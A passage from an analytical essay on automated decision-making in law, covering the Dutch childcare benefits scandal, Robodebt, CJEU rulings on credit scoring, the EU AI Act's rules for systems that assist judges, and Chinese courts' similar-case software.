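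Officials asked for the invoices, the contract and the bank statements, and decided whether the proof was complete. They also reduced the benefit to zero, demanded repayment and rejected objections. The model did not calculate debts or withdraw benefits.

Not every investigation started with a risk score. In July 2014 the authority decided to stop the benefit of about 232 families because it suspected the childminder agency they all used. The National Ombudsman described in *Geen powerplay maar fairplay* (2017) how the authority announced this by letter and only then asked the parents for evidence. That autumn it also reclaimed the benefit for the first eight months of the year from nearly all of them. A team that investigated fraud by intermediaries had singled out the agency. Without using a risk score, the team had treated the families as items in a category, which is the usual complaint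 about such scores.

### A rule that left nothing to weigh

The Childcare Act set the conditions for childcare benefit but had no rule for parents who met them only in part. Under Article 26 of the general act on income-dependent benefits, a parent who had received too much owed the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". The tax authority concluded that a parent with incomplete proof had no right to any benefit for that year and had to repay all of it.

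The Council of State accepted this all-or-nothing reading in 2011. It looked reasonable in the first cases, such as one in which the parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. From the end of 2012, however, the court applied the same rule to parents who had proved part of their costs, and from 2015 it saw more and more cases in which only a small amount was unaccounted for. Between 2008 and 2020 it decided 1,591 appeals about childcare benefit, and about 1,000 of them concerned benefits that the authority had reduced to zero.

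The authority had a serious argument for strictness. It could check few families and caught few of those who cheated, so parents would have had little financial reason to pay their own contribution if skipping it meant losing only that amount. Politicians were also demanding a harder line after a run of fraud cases. A uniform rule also gave the courts consistency, which the Raad van State still counts in its favour. But the rule was consistent only because it ignored the size of the mistake, so a missing €190 had the same effect as a missing €58,400.

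Some judges objected at the time. In 2013 and 2014, the Rotterdam district court reduced repayments in proportion to the error and explained its approach in a letter to the Council of State. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Rotterdam court never received an answer. Some judges and lawyers at the Council of State later recalled that it had been hard to voice their unease because colleagues put so much weight on uniform case law.

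The judges also could not see the consequences clearly, because another court dealt with debt collection. When they asked about hardship, the authority's representatives said parents could pay what they could afford for 24 months and would then be free of the rest. In practice, the authority left out some of the parents' other debts when calculating what they could afford, and some parents with a payment plan still faced forced collection. From 2015 the court helped to settle about a hundred cases. The settlements helped those parents but probably delayed a change to the rule for everyone else.

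The parliamentary committee held that the statutes did not require such harshness, and accused the administrative courts of reasoning away the principles meant to protect people. In *Tussen wet en recht*, Bart Jan van Ettekoven (2021), president of the Council of State's judicial division, conceded that the court could have read the Childcare Act differently. But he maintained that Article 26 was clear and that Dutch judges may not set aside acts of parliament for being disproportionate. He argued that the legislature had wanted this outcome. The Council of State's advisory division, which comments on bills, had recommended a hardship clause (a power to depart from the rule in exceptional cases). The government refused because such a clause might lead to disputes and frequent appeals.

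Van Ettekoven's concession matters more than his defence. Article 26 obliged parents to repay "in its entirety" whatever they had wrongly received. If the court had held that the mother of four was entitled to benefit for the costs she had paid, she would have owed only a modest sum. For parents with small gaps, the harshness therefore came from the reading of the Childcare Act that the authority chose and the court approved. The Rotterdam judgments show that another reading was possible.

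### One claim under both readings

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two judgments. The first concerned the right to benefit. The parents had received €15,937 in each of two years and could not account for €2,174.30 in one year and €8,016 in the other. The court held that the authority must consider proportionality when it determines what such parents are entitled to.

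Staatscourant's *Toeslagen. Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), a decree the finance minister issued in December 2019, set out a method for this. In its example, a parent receives €9,000 towards a childcare bill of €10,000 but pays the provider only €9,500. The authority now applies the same 90% rate to the €9,500 paid, which gives a benefit of €8,550, so the parent repays €450 instead of €9,000. By this method, the mother of four would have kept about 83% of her benefit for those months, because she had paid about 83% of her costs.

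The second judgment, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) reproduce with a commentary, was about the recovery of benefit. A mother on a minimum income had arranged care for her five children through a childminder agency in 2010. Two people at the agency applied for benefit in her name, and €34,566 went into the agency's bank account. Hardly any of the agreed childcare took place. A criminal court convicted both people of offences connected with false benefit applications, including hers. In August 2011 the authority reduced her benefit to nil because she had not answered its requests for information about the costs, and it demanded the full sum from her. It did not reject her objection until March 2017.

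| | All-or-nothing reading | Reading of October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to benefit for 2010 | None | None (she did not dispute this) |
| Effect of Article 26 | The authority must reclaim everything | The authority may reclaim less, or nothing, in special circumstances |
| The agency's fraud | Irrelevant, because the applicant is responsible | Weighs against recovery |
| Long-term hardship for the family | Irrelevant | Weighs against recovery |
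| Result | She repays €34,566 | Full recovery is disproportionate |

The authority could not use a newer rule to claim the money from the people who controlled the account, because that rule did not cover 2010. The court held that the victim of the fraud should not bear the whole cost of this gap in the law. It gave the authority 26 weeks to make a new decision with proper reasons, and did not set an amount itself.

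The minister's formula would barely have helped the mother of five. She had paid for almost no childcare, so a benefit in proportion to her costs would have been close to zero and her debt close to €34,566. A computer can easily apply the formula to the mother of four, but for the mother of five, someone needed to ask where the money had gone and whether it was fair to demand it from her.

Drahmann and Jongkind welcomed the result but found the reasoning surprising, since the most natural reading of Article 26 is that the parent repays everything. Van Ettekoven called the new reading an emergency measure that strained the text. It also did not guarantee relief for parents. When the court first applied it, on 4 December 2019, it found the parent's circumstances not special enough and upheld the recovery. In a later case, which Jongkind and Drahmann (2022) discuss, it held that full recovery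 was disproportionate.

### Blaming the model or the law

One reading of the scandal puts the model at its centre. This explains who was at risk and why discrimination could go unnoticed for so long. If two parents had made the same mistake, the one whose nationality or income raised her score was more likely to face a check. Parents did not know these scores existed, so they did not complain about risk profiles when they appealed to the Council of State (Raad van State). According to the Council, the use of such profiles never came to light in those proceedings. The written decision gave the legal ground for taking a parent's money, and an appeal court could check that ground thoroughly without learning why officials had picked her file.

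The model does not explain why a small error cost so much. The authority demanded €34,566 from the mother of five in 2011, two years before it introduced the model. That same year, the Council of State approved the all-or-nothing reading of the law. These dates fit the other explanation, that the law and the officials had removed proportionality before the authority used the model. That explanation also accounts for the 232 families, whose benefits the authority stopped because it suspected their agency.

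If the authority had chosen families to check by lottery while keeping the all-or-nothing rule, it would have discriminated less but still ruined families over small mistakes. If it had kept the model but applied the proportional method, the mother of four would have faced a manageable bill. Parents with a foreign nationality would still have faced more checks than others, which is an injustice even when a check finds nothing. The all-or-nothing rule therefore explains more of the financial damage, and the model explains much of its unequal distribution. Better human oversight of the model could have reduced the discrimination but would not have restored proportionality, because an official who understood the score perfectly would still have applied the same rule.

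### Averages in place of earnings: Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the law did require attention to individual circumstances, but an automated calculation left them out. Unemployment and similar benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared its records with the tax office's annual income figures. Where people did not supply payslips or other details, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

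Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. She earned A$26,000 in total, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. She had no income while on benefit, but the calculation counted A$1,000 as income for each of those fortnights and produced a debt. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The average was arithmetically correct but wrong for almost every fortnight of her year. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. The court later found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in such debts from some 433,000 people. The debts arose without machine learning, because the government divided by 26 and left people to correct its assumption instead of establishing the facts itself.

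### The Harderwijk judgment

The October 2019 judgments changed the rules for benefits. On 2 February 2022, in a case about a house in Harderwijk, the Council of State restated how courts review proportionality in administrative decisions generally (reproduced with commentary in Van Zanten, 2022). Police had found more than 600 grams of cocaine and €13,860 in cash in the home of a man and six of his children. His eldest son had been dealing drugs. The mayor, who had discretion to close such houses, ordered the family out for six months.

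Since 1996 Dutch courts had generally asked only whether an authority could reasonably have reached its decision. The Council of State now dropped that question as the starting point. Courts must instead ask whether the harm to the person is disproportionate to the aims of the decision. They may consider suitability, necessity and balancing, the last three steps of the proportionality test, but need not go through all of them each time. Their review must be stricter the more serious the consequences are and the more the decision infringes fundamental rights. Two advisers to the court had proposed three fixed levels of scrutiny, but the court preferred a sliding scale because cases vary too much.

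The judgment still allows harsh decisions. The court wrote that the proportionality principle exists to prevent unnecessary harm, and it agreed with the mayor that the house needed to be closed and that the father was partly to blame. But the mayor had not considered how closure would affect the family's housing, even though there was a real risk that the landlord would end the tenancy. The court therefore upheld the annulment of the mayor's decision on the father's objection and ordered the mayor to decide again. He had to establish the current facts, including whether closing the house still served a purpose more than two years after the police search.

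This test would not have protected the parents before 2019, because it applies where an authority has discretion, and the courts had held that the tax authority had none. The Harderwijk judgment expressly left open what judges can do when an act of parliament determines the decision.

### Dutch law since the scandal

Parliament amended the benefits legislation in July 2020. The tax authority must now weigh the interests involved and avoid disproportionate results. The law also contains a hardship provision for childcare benefit, which the government had refused to include when it introduced the system.

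Some conditions remained absolute. In September 2020 the Council of State held that Article 1.6(3) of the Childcare Act leaves no room for exceptions. Drahmann and Jongkind (2021) point out that the Act contains other mandatory provisions besides those behind the scandal, and that the lower house had called for courts to be able to test these too against general principles of good administration. The Council of State partly answered that call on 1 March 2023, when it held that a court cannot apply the ordinary proportionality test where an act of parliament leaves the authority no discretion. The court can decline to apply such a provision only in exceptional circumstances that the legislature did not take into account.

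The distinction still shaped official practice in late 2026. Stimulansz's *Stroomschema evenredigheidsbeginsel* (2026), a flowchart for municipalities from August, has officials identify the legal source of their power as well as test proportionality. It cites the Harderwijk judgment and calls for stronger reasons for decisions with graver consequences. An official with discretion must therefore weigh the individual's interests, while one applying a mandatory provision of an act of parliament can usually do so only if that act provides for it.

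## European Union law: when a score counts as the decision

In the Loomis case and the Dutch benefits scandal, software assessed people, but a judge passed the sentence and officials reclaimed the money. European Union (EU) law gives people special protection against decisions that software makes alone, and an organisation might hope to avoid those rules by having an employee approve each result. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, made that harder by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that help judges, though most of these duties will not apply until December 2027.

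### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely a consumer is to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

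OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in this protection. If the bank alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ a detailed account of its method, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know the method.

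The Wiesbaden court referred the question to the CJEU, which had never interpreted Article 22 before (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU examined the article's three conditions.

1. **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. **Solely automated processing.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data, which satisfied this condition.
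3. **A legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

At the second step, the Court considered how SCHUFA produced the score, not how the bank used it. On that reasoning, a bank employee who also read the application would not have made the score any less automated. The bank's conduct mattered only at the third step, as evidence of how much the score affected OQ. The Court warned that treating the score as a mere preparatory act could let companies circumvent Article 22.

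Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if the person affected never invokes it. It allows them in three cases: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, and when the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Germany had a statute on the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it properly covered the calculation of those scores, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. The CJEU added that a national law authorising automated decisions may not fix in advance the outcome of balancing the competing interests.

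### The explanation a person is owed

The CJEU dealt with secret methods in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency replied that this was a trade secret. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". A federal court found its explanation inadequate in 2019, but the agency told her nothing more after the judgment.

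The information CK did receive showed that she had very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether all this information was true.

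The CJEU set a different standard. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this entitles her to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she has to understand the reasons for the result before she can contest it. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

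Suppose the agency told her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could correct the date if it was wrong, or argue that a recent move is a poor reason to doubt that someone can pay €10 a month. But she still wouldn't know how much her age or sex had counted, unless the agency also showed how changing those would affect the result. This kind of explanation is easier to use than a formula, but it also makes it easier for the agency to choose which factors to disclose.

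A court can guard against selective explanations if it sees the method. When a company claims a trade secret, the CJEU requires the company to give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

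The Wisconsin justices had no such procedure for COMPAS and ruled on Loomis's sentence without knowing the tool's weights. But the two CJEU judgments would not apply directly to a risk score used in sentencing, because a separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice and has its own restriction on automated decisions.

### An official who follows 98 recommendations in 100

Suppose an official decides whether people keep their housing benefit. Software run by an outside company reads each file and recommends continuing or stopping the payments. Over a month she handles 100 files and follows the recommendation in 98.

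The CJEU has decided that one organisation's score can be an automated decision when another organisation "draws strongly" on it, but it has not said what percentage is enough. The Wiesbaden court supplied both the finding about "almost all cases" and the words "draws strongly", so the CJEU did not have to define heavy reliance. It is therefore an inference that 98% would qualify. Extending the ruling from a credit score sent to a bank to a recommendation made to a public official is also an inference, but a fairly safe one, since Article 22 also binds public authorities and the Court read "decision" broadly.

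The law is less certain if the benefits office runs the software itself. The CJEU was worried about cases where one company knew the method and another took the decision, but here the office would do both. A judge might have to decide whether the official's own decision was "solely" automated, a question the Court did not need to settle in the bank's case.

The figure of 98% also conceals a good deal. If the software recommended stopping the benefit in 10 files and continuing it in 90, the official's two departures could fall in either group:

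| | Both departures spare a claimant | Both departures go against a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to stop that she followed | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Recommendations to continue that she followed | 90 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Overall agreement | 98% | 98% |

The finding in SCHUFA concerned what happens to people with low scores, so the first row is the closer comparison. On that measure, the official in the left-hand column relies on the software noticeably less than the banks did.

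An official can also agree with the software without relying on it. If most files are easy, a careful official would reach the same answer unaided. The Dane County bail judge, for example, usually matched the tool's recommendation even without seeing it. The benefits office could test its official by having her decide some files before she sees the recommendation. If she still agreed with it in 97 of 100, the software would be changing few of her decisions. If she agreed in only 70, it would be hard to deny that she normally relies on it.

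If a court finds that the official relied heavily on the score, the practice is unlawful unless an exception applies. For a public authority, the exception will usually be a law with proper safeguards. The claimant can also demand the kind of explanation that CK was owed. If the official makes up her own mind, these protections for automated decisions do not apply, and the claimant has to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons and, in time, on the AI Act.

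### Systems that help judges under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies systems by their intended purpose, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Courts may use a listed system, but its developer and the court must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation, logs and human oversight. The list, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat help with either task as enough to bring a system under this entry. The software in the benefits office falls under a different entry, on public benefits, because administrative bodies are not judicial authorities. Other entries cover migration and predicting offences.

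A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the outcome. Article 6(3), set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The developer itself assesses whether its product qualifies. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting her behaviour. A tool like COMPAS could therefore not be exempt, however little it influenced the sentence.

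The exception for preparatory tasks is narrow in the Commission's reading. The task must come before the assessment and supply only general material, such as references to the relevant legislation. A specific recommendation on the case does not qualify, even if a person considers it afterwards. The CJEU had likewise refused to treat SCHUFA's score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. The Commission's draft applies the rules to courts as follows:

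| What the system does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment from the facts and submissions | High-risk |
| Suggests wording for a decision from the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Selects precedents for the facts of a case and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Listed but exempt (procedural or preparatory) |
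| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and flags facts it does not address | Listed but exempt (improves finished work) |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not listed |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not listed |

The last classification is questionable. The Commission reasons that such a system organises the evidence without evaluating it. But software that reconstructs events from hundreds of documents has to choose which events to include and how to connect them, and a judge may not notice that one is missing. The draft suggests that a transcription tool could become high-risk if it also summarised or selected the key arguments, and an incomplete chronology can mislead a judge much as a selective summary can.

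Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Recital 61 goes further for courts, stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation, but does not create a binding rule by itself. No article of the Act expressly reserves judgments to human judges.

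The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, even when the decision was not solely automated. Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This comes closer to the demanding reading of reconstructable reasoning than the ordinary duty to give reasons does, because a sound written judgment would not explain the system's role. But the explanation comes from the organisation that used the system, and the article does not give her the logs to check it against.

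### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for courts and benefits offices were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, six days before the original deadline. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that it left the substance of Annex III unchanged. The main dates are now:

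- **2 August 2026:** the right to an explanation in Article 86 formally applies.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for systems listed in Annex III apply, including classification and human oversight.
- **2 August 2030:** public authorities and their suppliers must bring older high-risk systems into line, even if the design has not changed.

The first two dates probably leave people unable to use the Article 86 right until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply before then, although no court has settled the point. The third date gives authorities a reason to buy early, since a drafting tool that a court installs in November 2027 could fall outside the high-risk rules for almost three years. The GDPR already applies, and the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital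 Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

### German and Italian limits

Germany and Italy each reserve some decisions to people, Germany according to the kind of decision and Italy according to the judge's tasks. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act rules out full automation where the authority has discretion. Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, applies whenever courts use AI. Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting the ruling. It makes no exception for routine cases in which the law leaves no room for judgement.

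The German approach allows authorities to automate large numbers of simple decisions and keeps a person in charge of cases like the expulsion of the convicted robber. But the protection it offers depends on the underlying statute. The Dutch tax authority read the law as giving officials no discretion over a parent with incomplete proof. A rule like section 35a would therefore not have stopped a computer from demanding the whole year's benefit back from her, provided that some other provision permitted automation.

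Italy's rule would require a judge to decide even a simple claim for an unpaid bill, which takes time but means that someone could notice an unusual fact. Article 14 of the same law is looser for public administration, allowing AI to support decisions and making the person who decides solely responsible for the outcome.

Neither the German nor the Italian rule would clearly stop the official with 98 matching decisions. She signs every decision, so an authority could argue that none is fully automatic in the German sense. In Italy she would bear the responsibility, and an Italian judge who adopted a draft unchanged would still formally have made the decision.

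### The objection about token approval

Critics object that laws requiring human review mainly produce signatures rather than actual review. An authority can install the software, give an official three minutes per file and cite her signature if something goes wrong. The claimant may then be worse off than under open automation, because Article 22 no longer protects him and the official does not properly review his file. The American bail trials suggest that people often depart from recommendations, but the judges in those trials were not working through a backlog of benefit files, so the finding may not apply to officials who are.

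EU law has a partial answer. After SCHUFA, a score that already determines the result counts as the decision, even if a person signs off at the end. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities similarly regard a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. The Commission states that, under the AI Act, a developer cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by adding a human. For software that flags departures from earlier decisions, the draft also requires "proper" human review, meaning that the reviewer reconsiders the elements of the original assessment together with the system's output.

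These rules help identify token approval more than they prevent it. None of them sets a minimum time per file or a maximum rate of agreement. A fixed maximum rate would be a poor idea, because officials could meet it by overturning a few recommendations at random. The Digital Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

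A claimant may also find it difficult to prove her case, because she sees only one decision, while the authority holds the records that would show how often its officials depart from the software and how long they spend on a file. The GDPR helps her somewhat by making the organisation responsible for demonstrating compliance. A court could reasonably ask an authority that relies on human review to produce those figures, though the CJEU has not yet said that the authority must do so.

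## Chinese courts: software that compares a judgment with similar cases

Chinese courts use software that finds earlier cases similar to the current one and compares the outcomes. In some courts, it also raises an alert when a draft judgment differs too much from the rest. The courts thereby gather the kind of information about their judges that a European claimant may find hard to get about officials, such as how often they depart from their software. The Chinese software serves a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases", which the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, promoted in its 2014 to 2017 reforms, as The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) explains.

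### Differences between judges

If two people commit the same theft in the same circumstances and one gets a longer sentence because the judge was stricter, the state has treated them unequally for a reason unrelated to what they did. Such differences also make the law hard to predict, since a lawyer cannot tell a client what to expect without knowing who the judge is. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, argues that AI is worth using if it treats people more equally than human judges do, even if it is imperfect.

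In *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (2021), a study of the limits of sentencing discretion, Wu Yuhao (吴雨豪) examined 47,655 prison sentences that 340 judges in Beijing's lowest courts imposed between 2014 and 2020. Wu estimated how much of the variation in sentence length came from the judge and how much from the case. The published variances also give the standard deviation between judges, a measure of how far a judge typically differs from the average.

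| Offence | Share of variation due to the judge | Typical difference between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a serious traffic accident | 5.3% | 2.8 months |
| Fraud | 6.1% | 11.2 months |
| Robbery | 7.0% | 10.3 months |
| Theft | 7.8% | 4.3 months |
| Intentional injury | 11.3% | 4.8 months |

Some of these differences may come from the mix of cases each judge received, although courts are supposed to assign most cases at random. The judge accounted for a larger share of the variation in injury cases than in other types of case. Wu suggests that this is because judges in injury cases must assess family quarrels, impulsive behaviour and the victim's own fault, which have no objective standard. Judges therefore seem to differ most in the cases that require the most weighing, which are also the hardest to compare with other cases.

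American bail decisions show a similar problem. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* examined 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

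A more famous finding is less reliable. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break.

### From the case file to the warning

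Since July 2020, Chinese judges have had to search for similar cases in several situations, such as when a court president supervises the case or when the applicable rule is unclear. An invented case shows how the software works. A woman with no criminal record stole 6,000 yuan from a shop to pay for her son's hospital treatment. She has confessed, and the judge has drafted a six-month sentence.

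1. **Extracting features.** Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, describes Faxin 2.0, a system that the Supreme People's Court developed for courts across the country. It identifies the facts, the points in dispute and the legal basis in the electronic file and combines them into a "portrait" of the case. The woman's portrait might include the amount, her confession and her clean record. In Shanghai's planned system, judges can edit the extracted features and look up the extraction rules, according to a tender document from the Shanghai High People's Court (上海市高级人民法院).
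2. **Retrieving matches.** Faxin matches the portrait with earlier cases and ranks them by authority. Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects for all courts to follow, come first. Ordinary judgments rank by the level of the court.
3. **Comparing outcomes.** Software estimates the usual sentence for a case with these features and compares it with the draft. Suppose the estimate is fourteen months, eight more than the judge proposed.
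4. **Raising an alert.** If the gap exceeds a set limit, the system warns the judge, a supervisor or both.

The fourth step has varied. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (Li Lin and Tian He, 李林 and 田禾, 2017), a report on technology in Chinese courts, describes an automatic warning for the judge to double-check the judgment. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork and official documents, found that judges must justify a departure from similar cases to the court's leadership before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a "correction" automatically. *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* (Zhou Shaohua, 周少华, 2020) warns against treating every difference from similar cases as an injustice, since no two cases are identical.

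Wu Yuhao, who would check judges' average sentences rather than individual drafts, tried two limits for flagging judges far from the average. A limit of one standard deviation flagged 22% to 28% of judges, depending on the offence, and a limit of two flagged 6% to 9%. Wu presents the choice of limit as a policy decision about how much discretion judges should have. He would leave most judges alone and concentrate on the few who are far from the average, especially for several kinds of offence. Of the 340 judges, 73 exceeded the one-deviation limit for at least two offences and only five for at least four.

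*人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI assistance for judges, trained a model on 460,486 published judgments to predict sentences and flag unusual ones. A flag does not establish that a sentence is wrong, and legal experts examined only two of the flagged cases, too few to tell how often a flag identifies a real mistake.

### The Supreme People's Court's rules on AI

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued an opinion that limits AI to an assisting role. However far the technology advances, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, and the people who decide remain responsible. Users may choose whether to accept AI assistance and may stop using it at any time. The opinion also requires that both the use of these systems and their results be traceable.

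However, the same article allows courts to use AI results as a reference when supervising judges as well as when deciding cases. The opinion lists similar-case search among the tools for handling cases, but puts deviation warnings under court management, next to tools for preventing corruption. A judge's right to decline the software's help may therefore offer little protection when the judge's supervisor uses it. The woman's judge could ignore the fourteen-month estimate and still have to explain the draft to a court president who had seen the estimate.

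The duty to search also limits the right to opt out. A judge can refuse to use a particular product, but must still search for similar cases where the 2020 rules require it.

### Language models and court workloads

The Supreme People's Court launched a Faxin language model in late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025). Courts in Shenzhen had introduced their own system that June. The Shenzhen system can retrieve precedents, draft reasons and analyse what the parties say during a hearing. A Shenzhen judge told the news agency Xinhua, in an interview carried by Newsgd, that in one case it flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions at the trial. Unlike a deviation warning, which points the judge to other judges' results, such an alert sends her back to the evidence.

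*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) found that Shenzhen judges first reach a decision, then have the model write reasons for it, and finally revise the text. This order protects the judge's first view from the model's influence. But because the model is asked to support a result the judge has already chosen, it gives her no particular reason to reconsider.

The published results mostly concern speed. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that judges handling civil and commercial disputes in Shenzhen resolved an average of 49 cases a month between July and September after the launch, up from 33 a year earlier. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports an average of 744 cases per judge in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. Assuming about 250 working days, that is three cases a day. A judge with so little time for each case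 has good reason to want help but little opportunity to check it. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from the software or whether the decisions were better.

Some evidence about sentencing comes from Shanghai, whose 206 system assists police, prosecutors and judges in criminal cases. The system considers more than 50 variables, from a suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him. Wu and Lin used data from Shanghai's prosecution service in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time, and judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations in those cases, compared with 65.6% in cases without it. Wu and Lin also report that sentencing appears to have become more consistent.

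The higher acceptance rate suggests that the system helps prosecutors anticipate what judges will do. It does not show that the sentences were fairer, because a model trained on past verdicts should produce recommendations that judges find familiar. Prosecutors may also have used it more often in straightforward cases.

### Which features make two cases similar

Whether the draft judgment in the woman's case is unusual depends on which features the software compares. Wu Yuhao's list of features for theft includes burglary, pickpocketing, carrying a weapon, confession and compensation, but not motive. It also divides the stolen amount into only three bands, so thefts of very different amounts can count as alike. A system with the same list would compare the woman with people who stole for different reasons. Adding her son's illness to the list would make the comparison more accurate but leave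 fewer similar cases.

Among the Texas magistrates, between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions did not fit any good simple model of their behaviour. The researchers checked a sample of these decisions against hearing records and arrest documents, and every one involved a data or form error, charges outside the county, or details that the judge had mentioned but the database lacked. A warning system would have treated these as departures by the judge, although the data were wrong or incomplete.

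Better records would solve part of this, but they would not determine which features ought to count. That is a legal question, and the woman's lawyer should be able to argue about it. Luo reports that internal court authorities in China often decide what makes a case "similar". Zhou proposes testing instead whether the punishment still fits the crime. Under that test, the judge could defend six months by explaining how the son's illness reduced the woman's blame, even if most thieves with the same recorded features received fourteen months.

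### Past judgments as the standard

Even a perfect match shows only what other judges did. If they have been too harsh, software that learns from their sentences will recommend harsh sentences too. Wu and Lin warn that AI can entrench earlier injustice in this way. This can affect defendants before any judge has considered their case, because prosecutors may show them the predicted sentence when negotiating a guilty plea. Defendants now plead guilty in return for leniency in 87% of criminal cases in China.

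Seeing similar cases may also raise sentences more than it lowers them. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) reports an experiment in which law students became significantly harsher after seeing cases with harsher sentences, while cases with lighter sentences had no significant effect. Most of the students had no experience of sentencing, so practising judges might react differently.

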